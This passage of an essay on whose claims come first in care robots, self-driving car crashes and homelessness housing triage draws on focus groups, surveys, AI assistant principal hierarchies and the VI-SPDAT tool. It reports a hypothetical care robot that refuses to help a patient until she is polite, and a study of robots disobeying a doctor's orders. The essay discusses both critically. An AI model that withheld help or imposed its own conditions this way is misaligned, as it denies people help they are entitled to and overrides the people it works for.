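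Researchers on the project put conflicts like this one to 123 people in 21 focus groups in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, describe who took part. Nine groups consisted of older people, aged between 62 and 95. Six consisted of informal carers, such as relatives and friends, and six of paid carers. Every group discussed the same four scenarios:

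- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers that would heal better if she moved about. She resists the robot's prompts to walk and is not honest with her nurse about it.
- Frank, 89, is isolated. His daughter wants the robot to help him join an online fishing forum, but he isn't keen.
- Nina, 70, has recovered from a stroke and is rude to her daughter and her carers. The robot refuses to help her until she is polite.
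- Louis, 75, uses the robot to play poker online and will not let it report his falls. His relatives want it to block the poker and alert them when he falls.

Participants mostly looked for an agreement before deciding whose wishes should prevail. They suggested, for example, that Frank could try the forum once and then decide, and that Marie could schedule her walks around her favourite programme. Some assumed that the user had accepted certain conditions when the robot arrived and could fairly be held to them. Many doubted that a robot could do the persuading, so they expected a person to do it. If talks failed, the older participants tended to let the older person's wishes prevail, while paid carers were less willing to give way, partly because they had other clients waiting. Anyone who considers only Marie and her nurse will overlook those clients' claims.

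Participants tended to agree with Sorell and Draper that autonomy often comes first, but they made a larger exception for safety. Louis usually gets up by himself after a fall, but once he could not. He lay on the floor for hours and developed a bladder infection, and his daughters-in-law then took turns staying with him. The groups mostly thought that he could have time to get up, and could perhaps choose whom the robot called, but should not be able to stop it from calling anyone. One paid carer suggested an alarm if he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. A delay like this also suits the widow and her son, because he does not hear about every stumble and she is not left on the floor until morning.

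The groups were more divided about the poker. Several participants thought Louis could do what he liked with his money. Some paid carers suspected his family wanted to protect their inheritance. Older participants spoke up for the relatives' interests because, as one put it, the children "have to pick up the pieces afterwards". Jenkins and Draper conclude that carers' interests should sometimes prevail. They think an interest in gambling for fun matters less than a carer's interest in not inheriting debt problems.

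Participants also ranked the relatives. Louis's daughters-in-law bring his food, clean his home and do his laundry, but several participants in different groups thought his sons should make the decisions because they are his direct relatives. Some gave practical reasons: a son could lift him more easily, or Louis would be less embarrassed if a man found him naked in the shower. Others thought it was a matter for his own children. A care ethicist should resist this view, at least when the sons do less. The daughters-in-law have taken on the responsibility and know how he lives, and a son doesn't gain that responsibility or knowledge just by being related to him. Participants didn't trust the sons or the daughters-in-law on medical questions, and most thought the daughters-in-law should have asked a doctor or nurse before they replaced his sticks with a walking frame.

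The robot can also watch carers. One paid carer objected to a machine that someone could program "to turn against me". Jenkins and Draper think using a robot to detect neglect is legitimate, though they note that this might make an older person trust her carers less. The groups of older people were the most willing to let the robot pass health information to professionals. This surprised the researchers, although some of the older participants called such monitoring unethical. A paid carer suggested that nurse and patient read the robot's record together, which seems much better than having the robot contradict Marie in front of her nurse.

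Jenkins and Draper also hold that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. This fits Louis's falls, because he spent days in bed after lying on the floor for several hours. It would be dangerous as a general rule, since a worried relative can describe almost any restriction on a frail person as protecting her future freedom. The relative should at least have to show that serious harm is likely and that the restriction will reduce it. Taking away Louis's sticks might fail that test, because he could then walk without any support.

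The focus groups do not independently confirm Sorell and Draper's list of six values. The researchers wrote the scenarios to bring out conflicts between those values, so it isn't surprising that participants discussed them. Most participants came from panels that the project had already set up, and some had taken part in its earlier research. Each scenario also has only one user, with relatives and carers, so participants never had to choose between two users such as Marie and Louis.

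### Does the owner decide?

Sorell and Draper's robot obeys the person it lives with, but somebody else may have paid for it. The Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, asked whether that matters. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports 325 responses to two cases. Emma, 68, is an alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself. She orders her robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. Jack, 42, is severely obese and has had a stroke. He orders his robot to bring him junk food against his doctor's advice.

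More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey the patient at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Almost half of those who said it should always obey a patient who owned it switched to "never" when someone else was the owner. Yet when the organisers asked directly whether a robot's obedience should depend on who owns it, respondents split evenly. Some people evidently let ownership affect their answers without endorsing it as a principle.

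These percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks, because Robohub's *Should ownership influence the decision-making of a care robot?* (2015) surveyed only readers of a robotics website who chose to answer. The change between the two versions is more informative than either figure, since the same people answered both. But respondents could see which detail the organisers had changed, and that may have led them to treat it as important.

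Owning a robot gives the owner some say over what it does. A hospital that lends Emma a robot may refuse to let it carry whisky, just as it may forbid its nurses to bring her any. But ownership alone does not give the hospital the right to have the robot lock her cupboard or pour the bottle away. Because Emma cannot reach the cupboard herself, a robot that won't help is nearly as effective as a lock. The less a person can do without the robot, the more power its owner has over her, and the weaker ownership becomes as a reason for refusing. The hospital would do better to explain her doctor's reasons and agree on the limits with her before it delivers the robot. One respondent proposed a gentler robot that refuses once or twice and then obeys.

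### When the doctor orders force

A doctor's authority over a nurse comes from training and the hospital's rules, so it is a better test than ownership. Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues began *Moral psychology of nursing robots* by interviewing 30 residents, aged 69 to 97, of nine care homes in southern Finland. Personal autonomy and trust were central to the residents' worries about nursing robots. The researchers then ran four experiments with a total of 2,150 participants.

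Participants read a short story in which a doctor orders a nurse to medicate an unwilling patient by force. Depending on the version, the nurse was a human or an advanced robot, and either carried out the order or respected the patient's refusal. Participants found the nurse's decision more acceptable when the nurse respected the refusal, whether the nurse was human or robot. They also found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human.

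The later experiments tested other explanations. In one, the researchers described the nurse as competent or incompetent, to check whether people had assumed that the robot was bad at its job. In another, they varied whether the patient survived or later died of an unrelated cause. The last compared a human chain of command with a fully automated one. The main findings held in all three.

Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people prefer robots that can disobey orders for the sake of moral principles such as personal autonomy. That is a little broader than the evidence, because the disobedient nurse in these stories always refrained from interfering with the patient. Participants endorsed a limit on what anyone may order a nurse to do to a patient. They might still be alarmed by a robot that disobeyed a doctor to medicate someone, or that left a patient the doctor had told it to watch because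 it judged another patient's need to be greater.

The stories were hypothetical, and judging a nurse on paper is easier than facing an agitated patient at night. They also concerned force, while most relatives ask for something much milder. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, earlier research found that people's judgements of a care robot depended on whether it repeated a request or gave the medicine by force, and on how ill the patant was. So the experiments are strong evidence against letting a son have the robot hold his mother down, but very weak evidence against letting him have it mention her walking frame twice a day.

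### A moral avatar for one, and for two

If the user's wishes are to come first, the robot needs a way to determine them when she is asleep or about to forget her tablets. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn suggests making the robot the user's "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. In *Machine Ethics in Care* (2024), she contrasts this with the Andersons' robot, whose principle was drawn from experts' judgements. She thinks it paternalistic for experts alone to decide which considerations matter in someone else's care, because reasonable people weigh values differently and so each has a right to make her own moral decisions.

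The avatar would work roughly as follows:

1. Researchers interview people who need care, to find out which values matter to them. They take their starting list from the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which sets out what people need in order to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life.
2. The new user chooses between options in scenarios where those values conflict. For example, should the robot disturb her if she has not moved for a while? Should it send her medical readings to a hospital?
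3. The software infers a profile of how she ranks the values, and the robot acts on it in new situations.
4. She corrects the robot when it gets something wrong, and the software updates the profile. She can override its decisions at any time.

A user who values her privacy and worries little about her health would get a robot that keeps its distance, while an anxious user would get one that checks on him often. The proposal is meant for people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired. Misselhorn argues that such a robot might protect their autonomy better than relatives or human carers, who may be tempted to impose their own views. In the widow's case, the robot would follow her wishes over her son's, even if she was asleep and he was in the kitchen.

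Suppose Rosa and Karl, a married couple who both need care, share a flat and a robot. Rosa ranks privacy far above safety, and Karl ranks them the other way round. The robot can often follow both profiles, by leaving Rosa alone when she is in the bath and knocking on the door when Karl is. The living room is harder, because a camera there is either on or off for both of them. If the software averaged their profiles, it would give privacy and safety equal weight, which neither of them wants. If each of them can override the robot at any time, it will obey whoever spoke last and may keep switching the camera on and off.

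Adding up their preferences doesn't settle whose claim comes first either. Misselhorn describes Jeremy, an early program by the Andersons and Chris Armen named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. Its user enters how pleasant or unpleasant each option would be for every person affected, on a scale from -2 to 2, and how likely that is. If the camera is certain to please Karl (2) and distress Rosa (-2), it scores 0, the same as having no camera when nobody minds. The result also depends on who enters the numbers, and Karl may underestimate how much Rosa would hate the camera.

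The avatar does worst when both of them need help at once. Suppose both fall. Rosa breaks her hip, an injury rated 8 out of 10, and Karl bruises his elbow, rated 4. If the software multiplied each rating by the weight that person gives to safety, 0.3 for Rosa and 0.9 for Karl, Rosa would score 2.4 and Karl 3.6, so the robot would go to Karl. This is plainly wrong, because Rosa accepted some risks to protect her privacy but never agreed that Karl's elbow matters more than her hip. The scheme would also reward people for exaggerating their fears when they set up their profiles.

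The obvious fix is for the robot to use each person's profile only to decide how to treat that person, and to compare Rosa's and Karl's injuries on a single scale. The rule about who comes first would then have to come from outside both avatars, either from somebody else, such as the care service, or from an agreement the two made before they fell.

Misselhorn defends a user's right to decide in situations that mainly affect that user, where other people's claims are secondary. She does not claim that her proposal settles conflicts between people who share a machine. When discussing utilitarian systems, she remarks that a machine responsible for many people who need care would be a different matter, and that this might be a reason to give each of them a robot. Two robots could have picked up Rosa and Karl at the same time, but Rosa and Karl would still have had to share a living room, and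 few care homes could afford a robot for every resident.

### Rules for general assistants

Companies that sell general-purpose AI assistants have had to write down whose instructions their software should follow. Anthropic did so in the constitution for its assistant Claude, published in January 2026, and OpenAI did so in its Model Spec, revised in December 2025. A care home could use such an assistant to speak through a robot or answer its call system, though neither company wrote its document for a hospital ward.

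Anthropic asks Claude to give most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, the businesses that build products with Claude, and then to users. This order is not strict. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests. If a life is at risk, Claude should point the user to emergency help regardless of the operator's instructions. Third parties cannot give Claude instructions, but it should consider their interests. If there are several users, the operator can tell Claude which of them has authority over what.

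OpenAI's most basic rules come first in its chain of command, and neither developers nor users can override them. OpenAI's other instructions come next, followed by those of developers, who correspond roughly to Anthropic's operators, and then those of users. Default guidelines, which developers and users may change, come last. Text from elsewhere, such as a web page or an email that the assistant reads, has no authority by default. People outside the conversation still have some protection, because the basic rules limit the harm that a user can get the assistant to do to them.

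In a care home, the home would be the operator or developer and a resident would be the user. A daughter who telephoned might be a second user or a third party, depending on how the home had set up the system. If she asked it to nag her mother about the walking frame, the first question under either company's rules would be whether the home had given her the authority to ask. Sorell and Draper would start with the mother, because they rank her first. The companies rank her below themselves and below the business that deploys the assistant, with some protections that the business cannot remove. A resident who thinks the robot works for her would therefore be partly mistaken, though a company has good reasons for this ranking, since it answers for what its product does and a user may want help with something dangerous.

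Anthropic and OpenAI both want their assistants to be more careful with vulnerable people, which may mean doing less of what those people ask. Anthropic lists the vulnerability of the people involved among the things Claude should consider when weighing a possible harm, and asks for more caution in consumer apps, where vulnerable people are more likely to be present. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 that put a teenager's safety first even when it conflicts with other goals, such as the freedom to explore any topic.

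### Authority and need

An order of authority specifies whose instructions count when they conflict. An order of need specifies whose condition calls for help first. They can point in opposite directions, as in these invented cases:

| Situation | First by authority | First by need |
|---|---|---|
| A resident orders tea while her visitor is choking | The resident | The visitor |
| A manager tells the robot to finish its round while a silent patient is bleeding | The manager | The patient |
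| Two residents with equal standing ring, one in pain and one bored | Neither | The resident in pain |
| A competent patient refuses a drug that his doctor has ordered | The patient, on Sorell and Draper's view | No contest, as only he needs care |

Greater vulnerability usually moves a person up in an order of need, but it can move her down in an order of authority, because staff and software become more likely to overrule what she says. A confused resident may therefore be the first person the robot visits and the last whose instructions it follows. Both may be justified, but giving her instructions less weight requires evidence that she cannot make the decision in question, and her priority for care does not show that.

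A chat assistant can talk to thousands of people at once, so nobody has to wait for it as a patient waits for a robot with one pair of arms. This may be why its makers have concentrated on whose instructions it should follow. But once the assistant controls such a robot, or decides which call a nurse sees first, a chain of command leaves out most of what it needs to decide whom to help first. It also leaves out the unconscious patient, who can't give instructions.

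Someone with authority can decide whose claim comes first when nothing else settles it. A hospital may instruct its robot to go to the patient in greatest danger, regardless of who is calling, and a patient who wants his tea first should not be able to cancel that instruction. The hospital has the authority to set a rule for everyone on the ward, but it must be able to defend that rule to the patient who waits.

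## Should a self-driving car favour the most vulnerable road user?

The state sets the rules for everyone on public roads, and in 2022 the British government added a "hierarchy of road users" to *The Highway Code*, the official guide to road use in England, Scotland and Wales. The hierarchy places the people most at risk in a collision at the top. Safe Driving for Life's *The Highway Code and the New Hierarchy of Road Users* (2022) lists pedestrians first, then cyclists, horse riders and motorcyclists, then drivers of cars and vans, and finally drivers of buses and lorries. The Code adds that children, older adults and disabled people are more at risk.

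Three rules set out the hierarchy. Under Rule H1, those in charge of the vehicles that can do the most harm have the greatest responsibility to reduce the danger to others. Under H2, a driver turning into a side road should wait for a pedestrian crossing it, and under H3, a driver should not cut across a cyclist going straight ahead. All three concern how people drive before anyone is hurt, and none covers whom a driver should hit. Cycling UK's *Why we need a hierarchy of responsibility in the Highway Code* supported the idea while it was still a draft, arguing that it would put the needs of pedestrians and cyclists first in people's thinking without giving them priority in every situation.

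In their position paper *Various Vulnerabilities in Highway Hierarchies*, Milford, Elger and Shaw (2024) explore what the order would imply for a self-driving car that cannot avoid a crash. Many people worry about how such a car would choose, and the order is attractive because it is simple, already published, and based on people's need for protection rather than their worth.

The hierarchy combines exposure, or how badly a collision would hurt someone, with dangerousness, or how badly that person's vehicle could hurt others. The most exposed road users are usually the least dangerous. A lorry driver is well protected and dangerous, while a pedestrian is neither. A program for crashes would also have to deal with people who are both exposed and dangerous, or neither.

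### A helmet and a child in the back seat

Suppose a self-driving car cannot stop in time and will hit one of two cyclists. One wears a helmet and would have a 10 per cent chance of dying, while the other has no helmet and would have a 15 per cent chance. If the car favours the more vulnerable person, or minimises expected deaths, it hits the cyclist with the helmet. Most people find this unfair, because she is hit as a result of having protected herself.

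Cyclists seem unlikely to stop wearing helmets, though this is a common worry, because a car would very rarely have to choose between two cyclists and a helmet helps in every ordinary fall. The complaint about fairness is stronger, and Rule H1 helps to explain it. The rule ties responsibility to the harm a vehicle can do, and the two bicycles can do the same harm. The helmet protects its wearer without endangering anyone else, so she has no reason to accept more risk than the other cyclist. The driver of a very heavy car is different, because the weight that protects him endangers other people.

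A cyclist without a helmet may be a twelve-year-old boy whose helmet was stolen that morning. A care ethicist would want to know this, but the car can't determine it in half a second. It should brake as hard as it can, regardless of whether the cyclist is wearing a helmet.

Suppose a girl of six is in the back of a self-driving car when a boulder falls onto the road. The car can brake and still hit the boulder, or it can swerve onto the pavement and hit a man of forty. He is a pedestrian, which puts him at the top of the hierarchy. *The Highway Code* also describes children as more at risk, but does not make clear whether that covers a child strapped into a car. The categories therefore do not settle the case, and the car would have to compare each person's risk of death. If braking would cut the girl's risk to 5 per cent and swerving would expose the man to a risk of 60 per cent, the car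 should stay on the road.

At a higher speed both risks might be 60 per cent, and exposure would no longer distinguish them. Even then, the fact that the man was safe until the car came towards him is a reason to stay on the road. A six-year-old whose parents put her in the car has not accepted the risks of travel, so the further argument sometimes made, that passengers accept those risks, does not apply to her. Her parents and the manufacturer owed her protection, but they should have provided it earlier, for instance by making the car go slower under a cliff with loose rock, and the man on the pavement does not have to make up for their failure.

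### The German rules

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a group of lawyers, philosophers, engineers, industry figures and a bishop, headed by a former constitutional judge. Its *Report* (2017) contains twenty rules. When an accident is unavoidable, Rule 9 prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, and bars people who create the risks of traffic from sacrificing people who have no part in them.

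The commission also doubted that anyone could program a choice between one life and another without raising ethical objections. Such a choice depends on the actual situation, including how the people involved behave, but a programmer has to judge it beforehand in general terms. The members argued partly from Kant, but their reasons here were similar to Noddings's for distrusting general rules.

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving followed in 2021. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, describes three requirements for a vehicle's accident-avoidance system:

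1. Its designers must make it avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take account of their importance and put human life highest.
3. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people further by personal characteristics.

Whether exposure counts as a personal characteristic depends on its source. A person's age and sex stay the same from one journey to the next, but a pedestrian becomes much less exposed as soon as he gets into a car. Putting pedestrians ahead of drivers also does not imply that a pedestrian's life is worth more. Neither Rule 9 nor the three requirements mention exposure, but it seems reasonable to conclude that exposure is not a personal characteristic when it comes from how someone is travelling.

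Vulnerability that comes from a person's body is harder to separate from personal features such as age. The same impact is more likely to kill an 85-year-old woman than a 25-year-old woman. If the software estimates that risk from how old each woman looks, it is using age, and the German rule's term "physical constitution" seems to cover frailty itself. So in a crash, a German car could perhaps use the British order of pedestrians, cyclists and drivers, but not the added remark about children, older adults and disabled people.

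Another part of the German position counts against even ranking road users by vulnerability. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand although it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. Steering towards people who wear helmets fails this test, because they know in advance that they will bear more risk. A rule that always spared pedestrians at the expense of passengers would also fail, though less badly, because most people are both pedestrians and passengers in a given week.

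So exposure can be a poor basis for choosing a victim even if using it doesn't violate the ban on personal characteristics. The commission's members could not agree on one case, in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. They did agree that cars should drive defensively and pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users.

### Forty million answers

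The best-known evidence about what people want comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car would kill. Hölzer reports that the survey ran in ten languages and gathered 40 million responses from 233 countries and territories. Saving more people was among the strongest preferences worldwide, and saving the young over the old was the third strongest. The preference for sparing people who obeyed the law was about as prominent. Respondents also tended to save people of higher social status.

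The respondents tended to sacrifice old people, who are among the most likely to die in a collision, so their answers did not show a preference for the most vulnerable. The answers also varied by region. Countries fell into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters, but too few people in Africa took part for an African cluster to emerge.

A more basic criticism concerns the forced choice. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray ran a much smaller study, with fewer than 1,000 participants, who could also choose to treat both sides equally. According to Hölzer, the share who preferred to save people of high status fell from 79.7 to 12.7 per cent, and 61.1 per cent wanted the car to treat people of all ages equally. Still, 53.1 per cent preferred to spare those who followed the rules.

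In their book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6 per cent of participants still wanted to save more lives and 17.9 per cent chose equality. Hölzer, citing the study's supplementary data, thinks they swapped the two figures. If he is right, even the preference for saving more people depended heavily on the lack of a third option.

The Moral Machine therefore records what people choose when forced to. Jean-François Bonnefon, a psychologist on the team, has explained that they included social status to show the limits of basing policy on such experiments. Even an unforced preference would need a justification. A cleaner would still have grounds for complaint if most people wanted to save an executive first.

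### Forty-six experts

The people who build and regulate these cars have more influence on them than survey respondents do. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025), in *All things equal*, interviewed 46 of them, including 33 with direct experience of developing self-driving vehicles. In one case, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians. In the other, a boulder falls in front of a car, which can hit it and kill the occupant or swerve and kill a pedestrian on the pavement. The interviewers then changed details to see whether the answers changed, for instance by adding people, altering someone's age or putting one pedestrian on the wrong side of the road.

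Thirteen experts kept their answers in both cases, and eight changed both. Seventeen appealed to the number of lives. Ten thought it most important to obey the rules of the road, and ten referred to who bore responsibility or had taken a risk. Eight would not let the car swerve onto the pavement whatever the interviewer changed, because the occupant had chosen to travel and the pedestrian had not chosen that risk. One expert applied this even to children in the car, saying that their parents must accept the danger. These experts protected the pedestrian more because of consent and responsibility than because a pedestrian is easily hurt.

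Five experts would take people's character into account, and one of them asked how valuable each person was to society. The German statute would not allow this. Three experts insisted on protecting the occupant. Milford and colleagues acknowledge that their flexible questions do not show how the experts weighed one factor against another, and that the results probably apply only to Western countries. An engineer's answer about an imaginary boulder may also differ from what a company puts in its software.

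The researchers considered six participants' answers evasive. One of the six said that the car had more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles. This resembles Amy's answer to the Heinz dilemma, which also scored poorly. The participant's reply is a position in its own right, although it may have been a way to avoid an unpleasant choice. A European expert group had recommended something very similar five years earlier.

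### The crash in Tempe

A care ethicist would object to both the survey and the interviews because they rely on versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. The people in these cases are usually strangers without a past. These cases also begin when the only choice left is who will be the victim, so they leave out the decisions that put the car in that position.

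*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) applies care ethics to a real crash. In March 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Citing the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, Parks reports that the software detected the woman six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times. Its designers had suppressed emergency braking to avoid false alarms, leaving it to a safety driver who was not paying adequate attention. The investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

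A car travelling at 40 miles an hour covers more than 100 metres in six seconds, which is much further than it needs to stop on a dry road. Nobody else had to die for this woman to live, so there was no dilemma. In Parks's analysis, the sensors detected her but nobody noticed a vulnerable person who needed care. He argues that no one was in a position to recognise her need and respond competently.

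Automatic braking might have saved her whatever anyone felt, so an engineer could fairly reply that the car needed working brakes more than it needed care. But Parks's question still applies to the people who decided that the car should not brake by itself. They relied on one person's attention to prevent a collision. By suppressing false alarms, they ranked smooth running above the claims of whoever might be in front of the car, even if nobody at the company thought of it as a ranking.

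The British hierarchy would not have helped her much if the software had applied it by category. A car that protects pedestrians more than cyclists, and cyclists more than other vehicles, must first classify what it detects, and the protection it gives changes whenever the classification does. It would be safer to treat anything that might be a pedestrian as one until there is good evidence otherwise.

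Parks also wants cars to support people's capacity to care. He suggests explaining risks to passengers in everyday language and keeping records so that a person can explain a crash and apologise for it. He would also have the car ask the passenger to choose a policy in advance, such as protecting the occupants, minimising harm overall or leaving the decision to the driver at the time.

This last suggestion is the weakest. Parks objects to sacrificing a passenger who never agreed to it, but a pedestrian has not agreed to the passenger's policy either. He also observes that the risks of self-driving cars often fall on pedestrians, cyclists and couriers, which fits badly with his later claim that passengers bear a disproportionate share. A driver also could not do much at the last moment. The European expert group cites a simulator study in which the automation failed just before a curve, and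 no participant who had two seconds to react kept the car on the road.

### What trolley cases are good for

Paulo and Kirchmair defend trolley cases as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase they take from the philosopher James Robert Brown. A philosopher can test the effect of one fact in a case by keeping the others constant, as a chemist does with substances. In a study they cite, about 90 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about 10 per cent thought the same of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. One person dies to save five in both cases, so the number of deaths alone cannot explain why the answers differ.

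The two cyclists served the same purpose here. Because they differed only in the helmet, the case separated exposure from dangerousness more clearly than a real accident could. The people in a controlled case don't have to be strangers either. One of the pedestrians could be the passenger's daughter, or a man the same car had injured the year before. Care ethicists are therefore right that the usual cases leave out relationships and history, but that is not an objection to every controlled case. Their complaint about earlier design choices is harder to answer, because adding those choices to the case would remove the simplicity that made the test useful.

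The test causes problems when people use it as a specification. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, points out that the outcomes of a real car's options are uncertain. Current systems cannot reliably detect age or social status, and cannot always count the people in front of them. Swerving also creates new dangers, because the car may roll over or hit someone it had not detected.

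A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping already limits swerving. A swerve must be at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking. It must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path or force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default.

Braking is sensible, and it spares the car from choosing between people by their characteristics. But whoever is directly ahead bears the remaining risk, and on a city street this will often be a pedestrian. How badly the car hurts her depends largely on how fast it was going when it began to brake.

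Sensor limitations can also put some people at a disadvantage without anyone intending it. Hölzer notes that smaller objects are harder to detect, which disadvantages children. Engineers can't measure the size of this disadvantage unless they record the ages of the people in their test data. A ban on prioritising people by age should therefore still allow engineers to measure how well a car protects people of different ages.

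### Sharing out risk before a crash

When a car passes a cyclist, it affects how much risk each of them bears, even if they don't collide. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy et al., 2020) bases its advice to the European Commission on this fact. Bonnefon, who had worked on the Moral Machine, chaired the group that wrote it. The report treats dilemmas as a limiting case of a car's constant risk management.

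The group recommends comparing the harm each kind of road user suffers with the time they spend on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 12 per cent of road deaths and 4 per cent of the hours people spend on the roads, a ratio of 3, while people in cars account for 40 per cent of the deaths and 80 per cent of the hours, a ratio of 0.5. A regulator could then require manufacturers to show how their cars reduce the ratio for cyclists, perhaps by slowing down or leaving more room.

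Bonnefon and colleagues would have self-driving cars give cyclists extra room only if the cars can detect cyclists reliably and the total harm to other kinds of road user does not rise above its present level. They see the extra room as correcting an inequality that exists partly because of how people drive now, not as a sign that a cyclist's safety is worth more.

Maximilian Geisslinger and colleagues proposed an "ethics of risk" with three principles, which Parks summarises as minimising overall risk, distributing risk equally and protecting the worst-off. In an invented example of how they work, a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road while another car approaches. The figures are serious injuries per million such encounters.

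| Manoeuvre | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total | Highest individual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| Pass wide | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Wait, then pass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

If the car must pass at once, passing close minimises overall risk (9 against 10), while equality and protecting the worst-off both favour passing wide. Somebody therefore has to decide how much each principle counts, just as a hospital has to choose weights for its robot. But waiting is at least as safe for all three people and delays the passenger by perhaps twenty seconds. Many ordinary conflicts on the road are likewise between one person's safety and another's time. In these cases the car should favour the most vulnerable road user, and its operator could easily defend that to the passenger.

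The same reasoning allows a car to consider personal features that the German rules forbid it to use in choosing a victim. The European group suggests more caution around young children, wheelchair users and people with impaired sight, if research confirms that they are at greater risk. A car may slow down because the person at the kerb is a child, but that does not mean it may steer towards an adult because he is not a child. Slowing down delays other people a little, whereas steering towards the adult could kill him.

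If a crash still happens, Bonnefon and colleagues would by default accept what the car did, provided that it had followed the principles throughout and that no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. In the Tempe case, investigators would therefore focus on the six seconds before the impact and on the decision about the brakes. A care theorist has good reason to welcome that focus, although investigators could still disagree considerably about which earlier actions were "reasonable".

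Averages for whole groups can conceal who is being hurt. Under a policy that reduces the ratio for cyclists as a whole, the ratio could still rise for couriers who ride at night and in the rain and who earn more the faster they deliver. A regulator who looked only at the figure for all cyclists would not notice, so manufacturers should also report injuries by time of day and place. Fineman, who objects to singling out vulnerable groups, might ask why the road has no cycle lane.

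## What happens when software sorts people who need housing or emergency care?

An agency that gives its only vacant flat to one homeless person leaves another outside, perhaps for years. American cities have too few subsidised homes for everyone who needs one, and for much of the past decade many cities used a questionnaire, the Vulnerability Index–Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), to decide who would be offered one. It applied, on a large scale, the idea that the most vulnerable person should come first.

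Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its money for homeless services to assess people by a standard process and serve those in greatest need first. *Looking Back at the VI-SPDAT Before Moving Forward* (Moses and Oliva, 2022) describes an older arrangement in which caseworkers had complete discretion, so a person's chance of a home could depend largely on which caseworker she got. OrgCode, the consulting firm that created the VI-SPDAT with the non-profit Community Solutions, also wanted to get away from "first come, first served" and from using housing to reward good behaviour. The two organisations released the tool for free in 2013, and by 2015 agencies in at least 39 states were using it.

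### From answers to an offer

According to *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020), the VI-SPDAT has 34 questions, most of which people answer with yes or no. They cover housing history, risks, daily life and relationships, and health. Some are very personal. The version reproduced in *Street-Level AI* (2025) includes whether the person sells prescribed painkillers, shares needles or exchanges sex for money. Wilkey, Donegan and colleagues (2019), in *Coordinated Entry Systems Racial Equity Analysis of Assessment Data*, explain the scoring for single adults, which works roughly as follows:

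1. The questions fall into subscales, such as medication, legal problems and substance use. A subscale contains between one and six questions.
2. The person gets a point for a subscale if her answers show a problem there. A second problem in the same subscale usually adds nothing.
3. The points add up to a total between 0 and 17.
4. A total of 0 to 3 leads to no housing intervention. A total of 4 to 7 leads to rapid re-housing, which is short-term help with rent. A total of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing, which combines a lasting subsidy with support services.
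5. The local agency uses the scores to order its waiting list and makes offers as homes become available.

The tool's score is a weighted sum in which every weight is one, and two thresholds determine what it recommends. It counts a person's layers of vulnerability without considering what each might lead to. Suppose a man with advanced cancer has been homeless for two months and sleeps in a shelter. He gets one point for his health and perhaps another because he can't wash without help, so the tool recommends nothing for him. A younger man with eight milder problems reaches the threshold for permanent supportive housing. A caseworker who knew both men would probably worry more about the first.

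### The same person, scored twice

Researchers who tested the tool in a Midwestern county found that 89 per cent of people who answered it twice got a different score the second time, as one of them reported in Homeless Hub's *New Research on the Reliability and Validity of the VI-SPDAT* (2018). This figure makes the tool look less reliable than it is, because it includes changes of only one point and people's lives change between interviews. But the researchers point out that one point can decide which kind of housing a person is offered.

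Scores can contain a good deal of error and still rank people roughly correctly, while people close to a threshold are offered the wrong thing. Suppose the top band starts at 8, and each score is equally likely to be one point too low, correct or one point too high. Someone whose true score is 8 will get 7 a third of the time and miss the top band. The same errors can never put someone whose true score is 5 ahead of her, since he can reach only 6.

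In their journal article *Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)*, the same researchers used the records of 1,495 people and found that scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness. The type of housing people received was a better predictor. Moses and Oliva note that a study of the youth version found the opposite.

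This is weaker evidence against the tool than it first appears. Permanent supportive housing is meant to keep vulnerable people from becoming homeless again. If the most vulnerable people get it and it works, they may return to homelessness no more often than anyone else, and their scores will predict very little. It is harder to explain away the finding that people with a health condition tended to score as less vulnerable, since the questionnaire is meant to find people in poor health.

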